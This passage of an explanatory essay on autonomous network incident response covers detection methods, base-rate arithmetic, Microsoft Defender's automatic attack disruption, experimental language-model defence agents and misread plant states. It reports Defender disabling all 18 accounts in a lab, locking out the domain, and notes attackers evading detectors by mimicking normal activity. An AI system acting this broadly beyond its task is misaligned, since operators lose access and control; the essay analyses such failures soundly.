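A network filter can work from the packets that pass through it, but a system that protects a whole network also needs reports from the computers themselves. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system on a test network of 37 virtual machines. On nearly every machine, the open-source monitoring program Wazuh checks each log entry against a set of rules and sends an event to a central database when an entry matches.

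Rules of this kind are called signatures. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) defines signature detection as deciding in advance which behaviour is undesirable and then looking for it. Nyberg and colleagues added 586 signatures from Sigma, a public collection, to Wazuh's own. A new attack may get through until somebody writes a signature for it.

Anomaly detection instead treats whatever is unusual for a particular user or computer as suspect. The simplest version is a calculation:

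score = (observed value − usual average) ÷ usual spread

Suppose an employee copies 40 files an hour on average, with a standard deviation of 20. An hour in which the account copies 1,000 files scores 48, because it is 48 standard deviations above the average. A learned model can do something similar with hundreds of measurements at once and learn which combinations are unusual. This catches attacks that nobody has described yet. However, the score measures how unusual an event is, not how harmful, so a new backup program can score as high as a theft. Axelsson also warns that an attacker may be able to train the system to accept illegitimate activity as normal.

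A single alert is usually weak evidence. According to an analysis of test results from 37 security vendors, cited in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026), alerts about single steps of an attack don't provide enough confidence for a product to act. The system therefore links alerts that share a user or computer, or that occur close together in time. A login from an unfamiliar country may mean only that someone is travelling. If a password-stealing tool starts on the same person's laptop two minutes later, together the alerts are much stronger evidence. The system acts when the alerts' combined score passes a threshold, and the right threshold depends on how much damage the action itself would do.

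### The ladder of actions

The table orders the usual actions by how much they disrupt. The effects are typical ones, and they vary between networks.

| Action | What it cuts off | Effect if the alarm was false | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop a packet | One small unit of traffic | A short delay while the sender tries again | Nothing to undo |
| End a session | One connection | The user has to reconnect and may lose unsaved work | The user logs in again |
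| Isolate a host (one computer) | Almost all of that computer's traffic | One employee can't work, or everyone loses the service if the host is a server | Staff release the host |
| Disable an account | One identity on every system it uses | A person is locked out, or an automated job stops | Staff enable the account |
| Revoke credentials across an organisation | Everybody's access | All staff must prove who they are, including those who have to fix the problem | Staff issue new credentials to everyone |

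The harm an automatic response does can depend more on its target than on the action taken. Disabling a trainee's account does less harm than isolating a domain controller, the server that checks logins for a Windows network. *Automatic attack disruption* (AvivSharon, 2025), a post on Microsoft's security blog, explains that fully isolating these servers could disrupt the business. Microsoft's software is therefore designed to restrict only the network functions that the attacker is using and leave the essential ones running.

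*Autonomous AI-based Cybersecurity Framework for Critical Infrastructure* (Paulraj, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2025) proposes splitting the response between software and people. In its example, a controller in a power substation starts making abnormal outbound connections. The software would immediately cut the controller off from internet-facing interfaces. The repair, which involves new firmware and a restart, would wait for an expert's approval if the controller is critical to the business. The example gives no evidence of how well the design would work, but the division is sensible because a firewall rule is easier to reverse than a firmware upgrade on a running controller.

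A more drastic action may not end the attack. In one live incident that Microsoft describes, its software revoked an administrator account's sessions and blocked the account. The intruder then tried to reset the passwords of that account and others, and to steal credentials from a backup device.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an organisation's network produces 10 million events a day, of which 100 are malicious. A detector that catches 99% of the malicious events blocks 99 of them. If it also misjudges only 0.1% of the harmless events, it blocks about 10,000 of those. Fewer than 1% of its blocks are then correct.

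| False-positive rate | False blocks a day | Correct blocks a day | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,000 | 99 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 1 in a million | about 10 | 99 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 million | about 1 | 99 | 99% |

The base rate here is 100 in 10 million, or one in 100,000. Ignoring it when interpreting an alarm is the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the idea to computer security and argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in a detector's performance. The journal version, published a year later, uses the example of a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that catches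 every intrusion can wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 harmless records. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at the same false-alarm rate, the share of real alarms falls only to 58%. Developers who want trustworthy alarms therefore gain far more from reducing false alarms than from catching the last few attacks.

Axelsson was writing about alarms that a security officer reads, and expected the officer to start ignoring them well before they became too numerous to investigate. When software blocks automatically, no one is there to ignore a false alarm, so each one causes a block.

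Real alert queues can be worse than the example. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study of security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks. Analysts there received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and only 0.01% were connected to a true attack, so a system that blocked on every alert would be wrong 9,999 times out of 10,000.

The main way to reduce false blocks is to combine signals. Suppose a system uses two detectors, each with the 99% and 0.1% rates above, and blocks only when both raise an alarm. If their errors are independent, the pair catches 98 of the 100 attacks and wrongly blocks about 10 harmless events a day, so the share of correct blocks rises from 1% to 91%. But if one in a hundred of the first detector's false alarms also triggers the second, perhaps because both mistake an administrator's unusual script for an attack, false blocks rise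 to about 110 a day and more than half of all blocks are wrong. This is the same common-cause problem as with the three pressure transmitters, so two models trained on the same records may add less protection than they seem to.

### When acting is worth the cost

How many false blocks an organisation should accept depends on what each one costs. Let p be the probability that the suspicious activity really is an attack, given all the evidence. Let C_fp be the cost of acting on a harmless event, and C_fn the cost of missing an attack. On average,

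cost of acting = (1 − p) × C_fp

cost of not acting = p × C_fn

Acting is the cheaper choice when the first figure is smaller than the second. Rearranging gives the rule:

act when p > C_fp ÷ (C_fp + C_fn)

Suppose a missed attack costs $1 million and wrongly isolating an office laptop costs $50,000, a high figure that might include a lost deal. Isolating the laptop is justified when the probability of an attack exceeds 50,000 ÷ 1,050,000, or about 5%. If wrongly isolating a plant controller costs $2 million, the threshold is 2 ÷ 3, or about 67%. The same evidence can therefore justify isolating the laptop but not the controller, so using one confidence threshold for every machine is a poor design.

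The detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% does not meet even the laptop threshold, because an alarm from it has only about a 1% chance of being real. Acting on every alarm would cost $500 million a day in needless isolations to prevent $99 million in losses. With a false-positive rate of one in a million, an alarm has a 91% chance of being real, which is high enough to justify isolating the controller as well. These results depend on the costs. If a needless isolation costs only $500, the laptop threshold falls to 0.05%, and the detector with the 0.1% false-positive rate meets it.

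The formula assumes that the action stops the attack completely and costs nothing when the attack is real. If isolation prevents only half the loss, C_fn falls to $500,000 and the thresholds rise to about 9% and 80%. The second assumption matters more in a plant, where cutting off a controller may halt production whether or not there is an attack. If the stoppage costs $2 million, isolating the controller to avoid a $1 million loss isn't justified even when the attack is certain. The 67% threshold makes sense only if the attack would cost $1 million more than the stoppage.

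The rule also requires a real probability, and a model's score often isn't one. A score of 0.93 means a 93% chance that an account is compromised only if about 93 of every 100 accounts with that score turn out to be compromised. Developers have to check this on realistic traffic, because a model trained on data in which half the events were attacks will give scores that are far too high on a network where one event in 100,000 is an attack.

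Microsoft uses the base rate to argue for prompt action on critical systems, where fewer harmless events happen and any given detection is therefore more likely to be real. This is a fair reason to expect a higher p on a domain controller than on a laptop. But wrongly cutting off a domain controller also does more harm, so the threshold is higher too, and the argument doesn't show whether p or the threshold rises more.

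The system can also wait before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* observes that acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring the signals makes the system useless, and proposes policies that set a waiting time. Evidence that arrives during the wait may move p away from the threshold in either direction. Waiting also gives a fast intruder more time, so it suits slow attacks better than ransomware.

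### Microsoft's automatic attack disruption

Automatic attack disruption, a function of the Defender security suite, isolated QNET's computer. According to Microsoft, the function first correlates signals from computers, user identities, email and cloud applications into one incident, then works out which assets the attacker controls, and finally contains them. To do this, it uses several kinds of learned model, including neural networks, decision trees, models of the links between entities, and small language models.

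The documented actions fit the middle of the ladder:

- Containing a device blocks communication with it, and the function can do the same to the network address of a device that Defender doesn't manage.
- Isolating a device, still a preview feature, cuts a workstation off from most traffic but keeps its link to the security services.
- Containing a user blocks that identity on protected computers without disabling the account itself.
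- Disabling a user suspends the account.

Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* says customers can exempt user accounts, groups of devices and network addresses, but advises against it because exclusions weaken the protection. To turn off the whole function, a customer must open a support case and give a reason. Once it is off, alerts continue but the system takes no automatic action.

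Settings for device groups range from full automation, through three "semi" levels, to no automated response. The strictest semi level requires approval for all remediation. According to Microsoft's setup instructions, however, attack disruption can still run without manual approval at the semi level, and only "no automated response" exempts a group from it. An administrator who chose the strictest semi level to require human approval would therefore get it for file cleanup but not for containment.

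Staff can undo an action by releasing the device or re-enabling the user from the incident page or a central log. Microsoft warns them to finish investigating first, because an attacker may resume as soon as the device or account is released. Some companies run scripts that check that every current employee has a working account, and such a script could accidentally re-enable an account that Defender had just disabled during an attack.

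Microsoft states that it keeps the confidence of containment actions at 99% or higher, measured on production data. It uses "confidence" to mean precision, the share of detections that are correct, so the figure corresponds to the last row of the base-rate table. Detectors first run in audit mode, which records what they find without acting on it. Microsoft then releases them gradually, and experts continue to review the results.

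A precision of 99% would be well above the 67% threshold for the plant controller. However, 99% is an average, and precision could be much lower at a company whose administrators work in unusual ways. Microsoft uses expert judgement, correlation and machine-learning outputs to sort correct detections from false ones, so the evaluation relies partly on the methods it is testing. The percentage also comes without the number of actions taken. If Defender contained 100,000 assets in a year, a 1% error rate would mean 1,000 mistakes.

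Precision also treats each action separately, and actions can do more harm together than apart. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a paper for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, shows how an attacker could exploit this. Enriquez built a lab network with 18 user accounts and imitated an intruder working by hand across several of them. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports that Defender disabled all 18, including the local domain administrator, and nobody could use the domain. Defender had correctly detected the simulated attack, and disabling a single account would have been an ordinary response. The cost rule misses the combined harm because it weighs one action at a time, and losing the eighteenth account does far more damage than losing the first.

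Enriquez had seen a milder version in a real incident in the spring of 2025. An employee entered a password on a fraudulent website, and within minutes Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The security analysts didn't realise that Defender had imposed the restrictions, so they took them for signs of a spreading attack and started an emergency escalation. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper but told CSO Online that customers should leave the function on and use targeted exclusions.

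Prinos and Brush, who work for Horizon3.ai, a company that sells automated attack testing, found different behaviour in the same product. They connected the real Defender software to a lab of eight machines and attacked it repeatedly with their company's tool. Between attacks, a language model chose which of Defender's fixed rules to switch on. Those rules made 51 of about 4,760 recorded blocks, and Defender's own autonomous layer made the rest. The rules' true share is probably higher, because Defender logs repeated triggers of a rule only once an hour for each process. The fixed rules also produced false positives, as one rule against password theft fired mostly on ordinary Windows processes.

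Throughout the trials, the autonomous layer applied containment to essentially one account, the one where the attack began, and left the administrator accounts alone. It was also inconsistent, with blocks rising from 111 to 991 between two baseline attacks run two days apart on the same configuration. Old alerts had accumulated in the system, which may explain part of the increase, and the counts fell once the team cleared the alerts between runs. Even then, blocks in one trial went from 71 to 924. A customer can therefore learn little from a single test about how such a product will behave later, particularly after a real attack has left dozens of alerts behind.

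### Agents that investigate before they act

Commercial products such as Defender act on live networks, but most AI agents for defence are still experimental. *COHORT* (2026) finds that, with few exceptions, these agents operate in abstract simulators or carry out prepared playbooks. Results are hard to compare across experiments because the settings differ so much.

Gao, Hammar and Li (2026), in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, tested a language model agent with 14 billion parameters on recorded incidents. The agent reads the logs, estimates how far the recovery has progressed and proposes several actions. It then simulates the consequences of each and picks the one with the shortest predicted recovery. If the next alerts differ from its forecast, it revises its theory of the attack and plans again. Its recoveries were up to 23% faster than those of much larger general-purpose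 models. The test used no live network, so these times are sums of the estimated minutes for each action, and the agent had no chance to cut off the wrong server.

*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) lets language models act on an emulated company network during an automated attack modelled on the DarkSide ransomware. When a sensor raises an alarm, a language model investigates using a limited number of read-only queries, then must submit a report in a fixed format that names a target and an action. The network block goes ahead only after ordinary code has checked that the report is complete and that the action is on an approved list. The check that the target appeared in the evidence the model had seen took place only after the trials.

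In 13 of 18 trials, the agent blocked the attacker's server and the attack stopped at one infected machine, with no files stolen. The block came 26 to 76 seconds after the model received its first prompt, not counting the time the sensor took to raise the alarm. In each of the other five trials, the attacker infected seven machines and stole four files. The model judged that there was no malware in one of these trials and never delivered a valid final report in the other four. The strict report format kept malformed decisions from reaching the network, but each rejection left the network undefended. GPT-5.2, the most successful of the three models tested, contained the attack in all six of its trials, while GPT-4o mini did so in two of six.

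An agent that investigates before acting can block more selectively than a fixed rule. In one trial, malware on a web server was contacting its controller at the same address that received the server's harmless monitoring data. A rule that blocked the address would have cut off both. The agent checked which program had opened each connection and blocked only the malicious connection.

Every block in these trials hit the right target, but every trial contained an attack. Barbieri and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot estimate a false-positive rate. A handful of harmless trials would also be too few to estimate it reliably. By the calculation used for shutdown functions, an agent that passed 100 of them without a mistake could still be wrong about 3% of the time. At 24,000 alerts a day, nearly all of them harmless, that would mean around 700 wrong blocks daily.

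| Work | What decided | Network and attack | Harmless activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Language model | Recorded logs, no network | None beyond the logs |
| Barbieri and colleagues | Language model, with a fixed check on its report | Emulated network, automated attack | Monitoring traffic, but no trials without an attack |
| Prinos and Brush | Language model chose the rules; Defender also acted by itself | Eight lab machines with the commercial product, automated attack | Ordinary system processes, no people at work |
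| Nyberg and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Trained in simulation, tested on 37 virtual machines, automated attack | Simulated users |
| Microsoft (QNET) | Commercial product | Live company network, real attack | Real employees |

Nyberg and colleagues came closest to testing false positives. They trained their agents in a simulator by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts to the penalties that follow. The agents could power off a machine or block its traffic to other parts of the network. They received a penalty for the service each action interrupted and for each machine an attacker reached. In effect, they learned their own version of the cost rule for a whole series of decisions. The trained agents then defended the test network for two hours against an automated attacker while simulated users worked.

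A hand-written policy that acted on every alert stopped the attacker but shut down so much of the network that its total cost was high. One of the learned agents also kept the attacker from finishing, at a consistently lower cost. Five people with experience in reading logs did the same task and had the lowest costs, mainly because they were better at recognising false positives. This comparison is small because it covers only five people on one network. They were also at their screens when the attack began, unlike the volunteers at the Dutch nonprofit.

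## Why do these systems misread situations they have not met before?

A protective system misreads a situation when its measurements no longer indicate what its designers expected or what they indicated in its training data. Conditions may differ from those in the training data, the process may slowly drift, or the system may lack the context that explains an event. A sensor may also fail, or an adversary may manipulate the input. Systems with fixed rules have the same problems as learned models, except that they rely on their designers' assumptions instead of training data.

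### Moving a detector to another network

Researchers test how an intrusion detector copes with unfamiliar conditions by training it on one network's traffic and testing it, without retraining, on another's. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) did this with two public datasets, CIC-IDS2017 and CIC-IDS2018, which share the same measurements and types of attack. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks, and recall is the share of attacks that the detector catches. The F1 score combines them, with 1 as a perfect result:

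F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Trained on | Tested on | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2018 | AdaBoost | 0.877 | 0.367 | 0.517 |
| 2017 | 2018 | Random forest | 0.897 | 0.683 | 0.776 |
| 2017 | 2018 | XGBoost | 0.996 | 0.235 | 0.381 |
| 2018 | 2017 | AdaBoost | 0.325 | 0.633 | 0.430 |
| 2018 | 2017 | Random forest | 0.538 | 0.401 | 0.459 |

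All three methods combine many decision trees, but they failed in different ways. XGBoost raised almost no false alarms on the 2018 data but missed more than three quarters of the attacks. AdaBoost, trained on the 2018 data, caught most of the 2017 attacks, but two thirds of its alarms were false. A company that moved such a detector to a new network could not predict whether the detector would miss attacks or block traffic needlessly. The paper concludes that current learned detectors are not robust enough for long-term use or use across different networks.

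Models usually score much higher when they are trained and tested on the same dataset. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026), a random forest correctly classified 95.08% of records on the UNSW-NB15 dataset and 99.79% on TON IoT. Its performance "dropped sharply" when it was trained on one dataset and tested on the other.

*Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (Hakim, Uddin and Anich, 2026) cites earlier experiments with the same pattern. Cantone and colleagues, working with office networks, saw near-perfect accuracy fall to chance. Bilal and colleagues found that F1 scores fell by up to 30 percentage points in experiments on industrial networks.

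Hakim and colleagues also looked for a cause. They trained four small models on Edge-IIoTset, a dataset from an industrial testbed with 14 kinds of attack, and tested them on two other industrial datasets, Gotham and WUSTL-IIoT-2021. Earlier research had shown that a detector could score well on a popular dataset using only the destination port number of each network connection. To remove this shortcut, Hakim and colleagues replaced the port numbers with four broad categories, but the two best models then relied overwhelmingly on the categories. The most influential category was 96 times as common in the training attacks as in Gotham's attacks, and 435 times as common as in WUSTL's. In effect, the models had learned a peculiarity of the testbed where researchers had staged the attacks.

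The share of attacks in the test data also affects the results. Hakim and colleagues tested each model on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, then on the natural mix, in which attacks made up 10.6% of Gotham's records and 7.3% of WUSTL's. Changing the mix could reverse which network appeared harder. Even 7.3% is thousands of times the attack rate of one in 100,000 used earlier for a working network, so a far larger share of alarms there would be false. Retraining on a small labelled sample from the new network helped some models much more than others.

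These experiments may overstate the problem for commercial products, whose makers can train on traffic from many customers. Hakim and colleagues also gave their models only 16 coarse inputs, because the three datasets had little else in common. The CIC test is harder to dismiss, since its two datasets share measurements and attack types.

### Water testbeds and slow drift

Engineers can avoid part of this problem by training a detector on a plant's own normal operation. Normal operation is repetitive and usually easier to record than a wide range of attacks (*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, 2026). Researchers often test such detectors on SWaT, a water treatment testbed with 51 variables, and WADI, a connected water distribution testbed with 123. Both are built from real industrial equipment.

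A detector that works well on one water system may work less well on another. *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2025), a review, lists two methods with F1 scores above 0.97 on both the SWaT and WADI testbeds, but finds that performance is generally lower on WADI. The detector in *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) scored 0.832 on SWaT and 0.615 on WADI, a difference the paper attributes to WADI's few and sometimes very faint attacks, and to noise that doesn't quite fit the detector's statistical assumptions. Scores may also differ between papers partly because of how detectors are evaluated, since *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models* cites evidence that the ranking of detectors can change with the metric and the test procedure.

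These scores do not show what happens when engineers move a trained model from one plant to another. *Ti-iLSTM* (2026) comes closer to testing this by training a detector on SWaT and running it on WADI without retraining. However, about 60% of its WADI samples were attacks. In the version of WADI that *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) describes, anomalies make up about 6% of the test data. Such a high share of attacks makes a detector's precision look far better than it would in a working plant.

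The recordings are also short. SWaT includes seven days of normal operation and WADI includes 14, so neither covers a change of season or an annual overhaul. HAI, a testbed that combines a boiler, a turbine and water treatment with simulated power generation, adds 50 attack scenarios but has the same limitation. A model trained on a week in spring has no examples of normal operation in winter.

Normal operation also changes gradually, which makes a model less accurate. CISA and its partners call this model drift and note that alterations to the production process can affect a model's performance. Suppose a pump motor normally draws 20 amperes, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the detector raises an alarm above 21.5. If harmless wear adds 0.1 ampere a month, the average reading reaches the alarm limit after 15 months, and about half of all readings then trigger an alarm. Engineers could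 retrain the detector every month on recent data, but its baseline would then rise with the wear, and it might raise no alarm even as the motor approached failure.

*CANDI* (2026) shows that readings shift within the test recordings of SWaT and of a dataset from computer servers, and proposes a method that automatically updates the detector while it runs. Choosing which new readings to learn from is difficult because a slowly developing fault can look the same as harmless drift.

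### The same command, safe or unsafe

These systems cannot judge some events solely from the activity they monitor. Loading a new program into a pump controller at two in the morning is routine during planned maintenance but may be an attack otherwise. The network traffic can be the same in both cases, so an intrusion prevention system without the maintenance schedule cannot tell them apart. Similarly, a planned data migration can resemble ransomware.

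Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, tested this problem with language models that judge commands to industrial controllers. One command was "Set machine speed to 100 RPM", which is safe when the light curtain (a beam that detects a person reaching into the machine) is clear and unsafe when something interrupts the beam. Another was to open a tank's inlet valve, which is safe when the tank is 50% full but not when it is 96% full.

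The test had 15 pairs, each with one command and two plant states that required opposite answers. A model scored a point only if it allowed the safe case and denied the unsafe one. It first received only the command, then the plant's safety rules as well, and finally the plant's current state.

| What judged the command | Command only | With rules | With rules and plant state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
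| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Ordinary rule-checking program | not tested | not tested | 15 of 15 |

The failure without the plant state follows from simple logic. Both cases in a pair give the model exactly the same text. If it always answers that text in the same way, it gets one case right and the other wrong. If it answers at random and allows the command with probability q, it gets the safe case right with probability q and the unsafe case right with probability 1 − q. The expected number of correct answers is therefore

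q + (1 − q) = 1

out of two, whatever the value of q. The three points that models scored without the state came from random variation between repeated answers to identical text.

Given only the commands, Mistral Small denied every one and scored 66% on accuracy, while Mistral 7B allowed every one and scored 34%. The scores differed only because 33 of the 50 test cases were unsafe, so accuracy alone did not show that both models had failed to distinguish safe commands from unsafe ones.

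The test is small, and its authors wrote the commands and most of the rules and ran no commands on real or simulated equipment. The four models are also far smaller than the best ones of 2026. A stronger model might well score higher when it has the plant state, but no model can reliably solve the pairs without it. The rule-checking program's perfect score shows only that the information was sufficient, because the same rules defined the correct answers. Taukoor and colleagues conclude that the final check needs the applicable rules and current readings from a trusted source, and that the plant state must not change between the check and the action in a way that makes the decision wrong.

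This also applies to a security filter that inspects commands on a plant network. Taukoor and colleagues also tested two language models built to flag harmful text. Llama-Guard 3 flagged none of the 28 commands whose danger depended on the plant's state. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but it flagged 26 of the 49 commands labelled harmless too.

### False readings and the Hatch shutdown

Fixed logic can work correctly and still respond to a false reading. A report in the files of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes a reactor shutdown that occurred when workers reconnected a pressure transmitter. The transmitter shared a sensing line, the small pipe that carries pressure to the instruments, with two water-level transmitters. The work disturbed the pressure in the line, so both level readings dropped and two trip channels received a false low-water signal. The reactor shut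 down as designed. The report attributes the shutdown to an inadequate maintenance procedure. Requiring two channels to agree did not prevent the unnecessary shutdown, because both channels depended on the same line.

Georgia Power (1994) reported another false low-water signal, which automatically started safety equipment at Unit 2 of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia during a refuelling outage. In the *Washington Post* report *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown*, Krebs (2008) traced the same unit's better-known shutdown on 7 March 2008 to a software update on a computer in the plant's business network. The software synchronised data with a computer on the control network, so restarting the business computer reset data on the control computer. According to Krebs, the safety systems wrongly registered the missing data as a fall in cooling water and shut the reactor down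 for 48 hours.

However, NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008), which records the plant's notification from the afternoon of the shutdown, describes a real fall in water level. The plant had lost its feedwater, the supply that replaces water as the reactor boils it off. The reactor tripped when the level reached 3 inches above the instrument's zero mark. Emergency pumps started automatically at 35 inches below zero. The level fell to about 60 inches below zero, still some 90 inches above the fuel, before the pumps restored it.

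The emergency shutdown system therefore seems to have detected the plant's condition correctly. The two accounts are consistent if the reset data disrupted the ordinary controls, which then cut off the feedwater. This is an inference, because the plant was still investigating the loss of feedwater when it notified the NRC, but it agrees with the operating company's statement to Krebs that the emergency systems performed as designed. Neither account mentions a learned model. It is not unusual for feedwater control problems to shut down a reactor. An Idaho National Laboratory study covering about five years lists the feedwater control system as a cause of 27 reactor trips.

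The company knew that data could flow both ways between the business and control networks, but the engineer who installed the update did not know that a restart would reset the control computer. Engineers later removed the network connections between the affected servers.

Missing data are dangerous when they look like a real measurement. A zero may mean an empty tank or a dead connection, and a controller can tell which only if the message also shows whether the reading is valid. The same problem affects learned models. The WUSTL dataset does not record four markers that network packets can carry, so Hakim and colleagues entered zeros for all four, although zero is also the correct value when a packet lacks the marker.

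### Inputs shaped by an adversary

An attacker can cause a misreading deliberately by keeping hostile activity close to normal behaviour or by corrupting the data a model learns from. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins* reports that three of WADI's 15 attacks were changes smaller than one standard deviation of the plant's ordinary noise. A detector sensitive enough to catch them from a single reading would also react constantly to harmless noise.

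Hakim and colleagues measured performance on unfamiliar networks and resistance to manipulation and found them unrelated, so developers have to test for each separately.

### Making a system decline to judge

One remedy is for a model to give no answer when its input is unfamiliar. The simplest way to do this is to write down the conditions the model was built for. Khlaaf proposes borrowing the idea of an operational design domain from self-driving cars, where it describes the specific conditions in which a system should work properly. For a plant model, the description might include a certain range of feed rates and exclude startup. Ordinary code can check these limits before using the model's answer.

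Fixed ranges miss unusual combinations of normal values. Suppose a pump's speed and flow normally rise and fall together, with a correlation r of 0.95. Let z₁ and z₂ be the number of standard deviations by which each differs from its average. Their combined distance from normal operation, squared, is

d² = (z₁² − 2r × z₁ × z₂ + z₂²) ÷ (1 − r²)

If speed and flow are both 1.5 standard deviations above average, d² is about 2.3, which is ordinary. If speed is 1.5 above average and flow is 1.5 below, d² is 90, although neither reading is unusual by itself. If the readings are normally distributed, only about one pair in 1,000 would exceed 13.8, so engineers could make the model decline above that value. They can also train several models and decline when their answers differ widely, or use a method that gives a margin of error, as the hydrogen forecaster does.

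These methods detect unfamiliar input, which is not always dangerous. A d² of 90 could come from a blocked pipe, a broken flow meter or a planned test. Real emergencies are rare, so they too are likely to look unfamiliar. A model that abstains on unfamiliar input may therefore abstain most often in emergencies, when a decision is most needed.

Familiar input can also be misleading. In Taukoor's pairs, the command text does not show whether the light curtain is clear and looks equally ordinary either way, so a measure of unfamiliarity cannot distinguish the two cases. An adversary who imitates normal activity can defeat such a measure for the same reason.

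Language models do not reliably decline to give a verdict either. When they had the rules but not the plant state, Qwen gave no clear verdict in 37 of the 50 cases and Llama in 15. This was probably not caution, because both models gave a verdict in every case when Taukoor and colleagues allowed longer answers and reran the test, still without the plant state and with three repeats instead of five. The instructions asked only for "allow" or "deny", so the test does not show how the models would behave with "defer" as a third option. Taukoor and colleagues recommend adding that option and passing deferred decisions to a check that has the plant state.

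Even then, something has to happen while the decision is pending. If a shutdown model abstains and the plant keeps running, abstaining has the same effect as deciding that there is no danger. Let a be the share of real dangers on which the model abstains, and m the share of the remaining dangers that it misses. If no other protection acts, the probability of failure on demand is

a + (1 − a) × m if the plant keeps running

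(1 − a) × m if the plant shuts down

If a is 5% and m is 1%, these are about 0.06 and 0.0095. Shutting down is more than six times safer by this measure, but it causes a spurious trip whenever the model abstains on a harmless reading.

If a plant's model can add shutdowns but never veto them, the fixed shutdown rules still apply when the model abstains. Intrusion prevention seldom has a comparable backstop, because no fixed rule covers every attack. Its designers must decide whether the system should then let suspicious activity continue, block it, or ask a person who may not answer in time.

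### Do people judge unfamiliar emergencies better?

People misread new situations too. Exida's success rate for trained operators assumes clear indications and enough time, and a new kind of emergency may allow neither. In the incident Enriquez described, analysts mistook Defender's own restrictions for a spreading attack. Staff at the internet company Cloudflare have also mistaken an internal fault for an attack. Handing every unfamiliar case to a person therefore does not guarantee a correct decision.

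Few studies directly compare people with these systems. In the experiment by Nyberg and colleagues, five people did better than the learned agents, which favours human judgement, but the experiment was not designed to test responses to unfamiliar situations. The cross-network and testbed studies compare models with one another, and Taukoor and colleagues did not test human operators.

A useful experiment would give operators and models the same unfamiliar plant fault, with the same readings and time limit, and count both missed dangers and needless shutdowns. A second version should let both seek more information, because part of a person's advantage in a real plant may come from being able to call the maintenance crew or go and look at the pump. Designers could give a model access to maintenance records and cameras.

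The result might also change once the AI is in use. CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment manually, and that false alarms from the AI can distract them and lead them to make more mistakes. An experiment with operators who still run the plant by hand every day could overestimate how well they would take over after years of relying on the system.

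## Who holds the authority when the machine acts alone, and what happens when a shared part fails?

People still make the choices that lead software to isolate a laptop without approval, but they make them in advance, often at another company, and without knowing which laptop it will be. The operator who used to approve such actions now mostly learns of them afterwards.

| Choice | Who usually makes it | What it settles |
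|---|---|---|
| Trip limit in a plant | The site's own engineers | The pressure at which the valve closes |
| Training data and model | The vendor | What counts as unusual activity |
| Threshold for acting | The vendor, sometimes with customer settings | How many harmless events the system blocks |
| Defaults and exclusions | The vendor sets them and the customer may change some | Which machines the software may cut off without approval |
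| Release of updates | The vendor, with some customer control | When a new rule reaches every machine |

The first row differs from the others in how far a mistake spreads. Engineers set the limits of an emergency shutdown system for one plant, so a mistake in them affects that plant, whereas a security vendor makes its choices once for all its customers. If a vendor with 20,000 customers lowers the score at which its software isolates a computer, and each customer then has one more false isolation a week, the change causes 20,000 needless isolations a week that nobody at those companies decided to accept.

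Customers can often change the settings, as with Defender's exclusions, but many keep the defaults. In May 2026 Microsoft began sending updates for Defender's detection software separately from the monthly Windows updates. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft changes how Defender for Endpoint EDR updates are delivered on Windows* (2026), organisations that use Microsoft's standard update service did not need to do anything. This is convenient, but it also means that the timing of security updates on their computers changed without them deciding it.

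### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that stands between websites and their visitors, speeding up pages and filtering out attacks. Every request passes through its proxy, the software that inspects and forwards traffic. One module of the proxy, Bot Management, uses a machine-learning model to score each request, and a low score means the request probably came from a program, not a person. A site's owner can write a fixed rule that blocks requests with low scores, but Cloudflare supplies the scores that trigger the rule.

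Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account of how this module brought down much of its network. The model needs a file listing its features, which are the traits of a request it uses to make a prediction. A database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each new version to all its machines. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions so that users could see details of some underlying tables as well as the main ones. The query did not specify which set of tables to use, so it began to return duplicates.

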